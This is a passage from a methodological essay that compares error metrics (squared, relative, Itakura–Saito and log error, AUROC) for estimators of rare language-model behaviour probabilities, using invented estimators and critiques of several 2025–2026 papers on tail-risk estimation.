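| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The next table gives the mean of each loss over the five targets. Two of the losses require replacing A's zeros with a floor. The last column is the constant baseline.

| Loss | A | B | C | Constant baseline |
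|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Relative error | 0.4 | 9 | 1.47 | 0.78 |
| Itakura–Saito loss, floor 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.2 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 3.10 |
| Itakura–Saito loss, floor 10⁻¹² | 2,196 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 3.10 |
| Log squared error, floor 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.30 | 5.30 | 1.21 | 10.6 |
| Log squared error, floor 10⁻¹² | 26.5 | 5.30 | 1.21 | 10.6 |

A does best under squared error and relative error, and C does best under the other two losses. A's squared error is tiny because the targets it misses are tiny, while more than 99% of C's comes from the target at 10⁻⁵. Each of A's zeros has a relative error of 1, and each of C's threefold overestimates has a relative error of 2. C's overall relative error would fall from 1.47 to 1 if it returned zero for every target.

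A's rank under log squared error depends on the floor. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, A has one error of two orders of magnitude and one of a single order. Their squares sum to five, as do the squares of B's five one-order errors, so A and B tie. With a floor of 10⁻¹², A's loss is five times B's. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, the smallest true probability in the test, A's loss would be 1.06, lower than C's.

B can also rank first if the evaluator fits a correction to each estimator's outputs before scoring them, as Wu and Hilton do. The correction divides B's estimates by ten, which makes them exact. No such correction makes A or C exact.

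### What to report

Describing all three estimators requires a short list of figures rather than a single number. In the table, the chosen loss is Itakura–Saito loss with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, and each estimator returns the same values in every run.

| What to report | A | B | C | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot of raw estimates against true probabilities, on log axes | On the diagonal, then two zeros | A parallel line above the diagonal | A zigzag around the diagonal | Patterns that an average hides |
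| Number of zeros | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | Searches that found nothing |
| Median of log₁₀ r | 0 | +1 | +0.48 | A consistent bias |
| Share within a factor of ten | 60% | 100% | 100% | Estimates of the wrong order of magnitude |
| Share underestimated | 40% | 0% | 40% | Overlooked hazards |
| One loss, chosen in advance | 20.2 | 1.40 | 0.62 | Errors that matter for the intended use |
| That loss divided by the constant baseline | 6.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Estimates no better than one fixed guess |
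| Results by decade | Fails below 10⁻⁷ | Same throughout | Same throughout | Failure on the rarest targets |
| CoV between runs | 0, undefined for the zeros | 0 | 0 | Results that depend on luck |

Each of these figures can mislead on its own. A has the best median error, although it misses two of the five targets. C's median suggests an upward bias, but only because three of its five errors happen to be upward. All of B's estimates are within a factor of ten of the true values, but none would be if B were eleven times too high. A and C underestimate equally often, but C's underestimates are off by a factor of 3, while A's are zeros. B's CoV of zero would look like high precision to anyone who did not know the true values.

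The evaluator should choose the loss before seeing the results and describe its asymmetry in plain terms, for example that it penalizes a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as much as a tenfold overestimate. Readers with different priorities can then tell whether the ranking applies to them. The evaluator should also state the floor or shift used for zeros, since it moved A from first place to last in the example.

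Parulekar and Liu do nearly everything on this list, but their main comparison has no constant baseline. They plot each target as a point and place the zeros along the bottom edge, which makes the failed searches of MHIS and ITGIS and the upward shift of QLD easy to see. They also compare several losses side by side and measure variation between runs separately from differences between targets.

### Absolute and logarithmic error together

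In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report two error figures for the same forecasts. For each query to a language model, they compute the probability that the response shows some unwanted behavior. They use 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. Their Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits one distribution to all the probabilities in the test set.

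They report the average absolute error, |p̂ − p|, and the average absolute log error in base 10, because the first captures errors in large probabilities and the second captures errors in small ones. In the main test, the log error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal method, equivalent to factors of about 50 and 250. The average absolute errors were all below 0.02, so both methods would have looked accurate on that metric alone.

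The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which sounds much better than an average error of a factor of 50. Both figures can be right if a minority of forecasts were very bad. If they cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average, which a reader can't work out from either figure alone.

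The two metrics can also disagree about which method is better. In one test, Jones and colleagues measured how often a model chose the undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions, summarized over groups of ten questions:

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Average absolute log error | 0.104 | 0.136 |
| Share underestimated | 21.5% | 80.3% |

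The log-normal method is better by absolute error but worse by log error, probably in part because of the direction of the errors. If the true value is 0.4, a forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.5 is off by 0.20, and one that is too low by the same factor is off by 0.13, although their log errors are equal in size. Absolute error therefore favors the method that usually underestimates. These probabilities are not small, so the reversal does not depend on extreme values.

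Another of their tests separates bias from noise. They forecast the fraction of queries whose probability of the behavior exceeds a threshold, using 1,000 random test sets for each setting. They scored the individual forecasts, then the forecast averaged in log space over the test sets. Averaging cut the Gumbel-tail method's log error from 0.80 to 0.38, so much of its error was noise from the random choice of test set. The log-normal method's error fell only from 3.66 to 3.45, so nearly all of it was bias. Its error on individual forecasts also rose with larger test sets, from 3.3 with 100 queries to 4.0 with 1,000.

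Labels matter when a paper reports two kinds of error. One appendix table lists "mean absolute error" values of 1.1 to 2.7 for the probability that at least one response shows the behavior. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, and the table's averages match the log errors in the main text, so the caption must be wrong.

### How often should a good method underestimate?

In the main test, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that both are biased, because "an unbiased method should underestimate 50% of the time".

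This is true if "unbiased" means that the median estimate equals the true value. In statistics, it usually means that the mean does. An estimator with the right mean can still underestimate in almost every run, like the earlier one that returns 100p in 1% of runs and zero otherwise. Importance sampling estimates are often skewed in the same way. A high share of underestimates therefore suggests that a typical run will return too low a value, but it does not show that the mean is wrong.

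Even for the median, 50% is the wrong benchmark here, because the worst-query risk is itself random. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds this level is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A method that estimated this level exactly would therefore underestimate the worst-query risk 63% of the time. The log-normal method instead forecasts the expected maximum. If that expectation is taken on the scale where the fitted distribution is normal, the maximum exceeds it about 43% of the time. Against these benchmarks, the Gumbel-tail method underestimates too rarely (34% of the time rather than 63%) and the log-normal method too often (72% rather than 43%). Jones and colleagues are right that both are biased, but the Gumbel-tail method is more biased toward overestimation than their comparison with 50% suggests.

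### Zeros, exclusions and signs

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's response to a given query is harmful. It compares importance sampling with crude Monte Carlo, using 10,000 ordinary samples per query as the reference. Its main error metric is the average log-ratio of estimate to reference. It also plots estimates against references on log axes and counts the queries for which each method returns a positive estimate.

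They do not specify whether the average is of absolute or signed log-ratios. In a signed average, overestimates and underestimates cancel. Estimator C would then average 0.10 in base 10, a factor of 1.25, although every estimate is off by a factor of 3. A signed average measures bias and an unsigned one measures total error, so a paper that reports an average log-ratio needs to state which it used.

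In the plotted comparison, Angell and colleagues exclude queries with a reference of zero and raise estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value. The exclusion removes many of the rarest events. For Phi-4, one of the five models tested, it removes 73% of the 313 queries because they produced no harmful response in 10,000 samples. The remaining queries can have inflated references. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples, which would make its reference 10⁻⁴ or more. An exact estimate would then appear to be at least ten times too low.

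The floor of 10⁻⁶ matters most for crude Monte Carlo. With 1,000 samples and p = 10⁻⁴, about 90% of its estimates are zero. If the same floor applies in the average log-ratio, each zero counts as a hundredfold underestimate, but with a floor of 10⁻⁵ it would count as a tenfold one. The advantage of importance sampling on the rarest queries therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Counting positive estimates avoids the constant, but it treats any positive number as a success, however wrong, so B would get a perfect score.

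The references also limit how far down the comparison reaches. Angell and colleagues print one importance sampling estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 samples cannot distinguish from 10⁻⁵. Ten occurrences in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, so even a reference of 10⁻³ is uncertain by nearly a factor of two in each direction. (The paper prints the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a slip in the exponent.)

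They compare versions of their own sampler by mean squared error, which mostly reflects the queries with the highest probabilities. A version chosen this way might not be the best for rare responses. They don't report the share of underestimates, a constant baseline or a breakdown of the errors by decade of probability.

### Precision without a known answer

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) has no independent reference for its rarest events. It estimates the distribution of two scores, reading difficulty and text probability, over the outputs of a small model trained on children's stories. Each bar of the resulting histogram is an estimated probability, and the rare events are the bars at the two ends. The method samples from distributions tilted toward extreme scores and then reweights the results.

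Their main error figure is half the width of a 96% confidence interval divided by the estimate. For a roughly normal estimate, this is about twice the CoV. In the tails, the figure is much smaller for their method than for direct sampling. Like the CoV, however, it would not reveal a kind of text that all the sampling chains missed.

Direct sampling leaves many of these bars empty, and the relative width for an empty bar is undefined. Dorman and colleagues try replacing the missing height with either half the smallest nonzero bar or their own method's estimate. The second choice makes direct sampling look far worse, but it assumes their method is right.

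They also check whether the estimates have settled by comparing each bar's final height with its height after half of the sampling steps. They divide the difference by the final height, find ratios close to 1 in parts of the tails, and conclude that the estimates there may still change substantially but are "likely of the right order of magnitude". The ratio alone cannot support that conclusion because it has the same flaw as relative error. It is 1 if a bar's height halved between the two checks and 0.99 if the height grew a hundredfold. The absolute log-ratio of the two heights would be 0.3 in the first case and 2 in the second.

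Dorman and colleagues could check part of the histogram independently, because they drew about 4.2 million outputs directly. That is enough to measure a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to within about 10%, so they could report log errors for the bars above that level. Disagreement there would be a clear warning, though agreement would not prove that the tails are right.

For some events, better references are possible. Yang and colleagues mainly study events in which a chosen token appears anywhere in a response. For the reference, they sample ordinary responses and, in each one, add up the probabilities that the model gives the token at each position, stopping once the token appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, and every response contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. For their rarest event on GPT-2 Small, the reference has a relative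 standard error of only 0.74%.

References like these can expose failures that a confidence interval misses. Yang and colleagues tested the approach of Dorman and colleagues on events with known probabilities, and it found no occurrences of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and the result may not carry over to the original histograms because the events differ from the scores for which Dorman and colleagues designed their approach.

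### Ranking prompts instead of estimating probabilities

The 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, uses a metric that depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size. They take harmful prompts with which a model never complied in 100 rollouts (sampled responses) and divide them into those with at least one compliant response in 100,000 rollouts and those with none. Their metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the second, with ties counting as half.

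Multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the AUROC unchanged, so B would have a perfect score. All three invented estimators would have perfect scores if the dividing line fell between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The AUROC is useful for deciding which prompts to investigate first, but not for estimating the expected number of failures among a billion responses, because it doesn't measure whether the estimates are even roughly the right size.

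Pernice and Aranguri's headline result is that their method matches the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. This saving applies to sorting prompts, and the saving for estimating their probabilities could be larger or smaller. They plot the extrapolated and measured rates for individual prompts, but give no overall log error, bias or share of underestimates. They average the AUROC over 500 simulations, which gives a stable figure but hides how much one run could vary.

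The two groups are also noisy. A prompt with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of producing no compliant response in 100,000 rollouts and so joining the "never" group. Even the exact probabilities would therefore usually give an AUROC below 1. The simulation favors ordinary sampling because it draws that method's results from the same 100,000 rollouts that define the groups. Ordinary sampling therefore always estimates zero for a prompt in the "never" group, whereas fresh rollouts would occasionally produce a compliant response. Correcting this flaw would probably increase the new method's measured saving.
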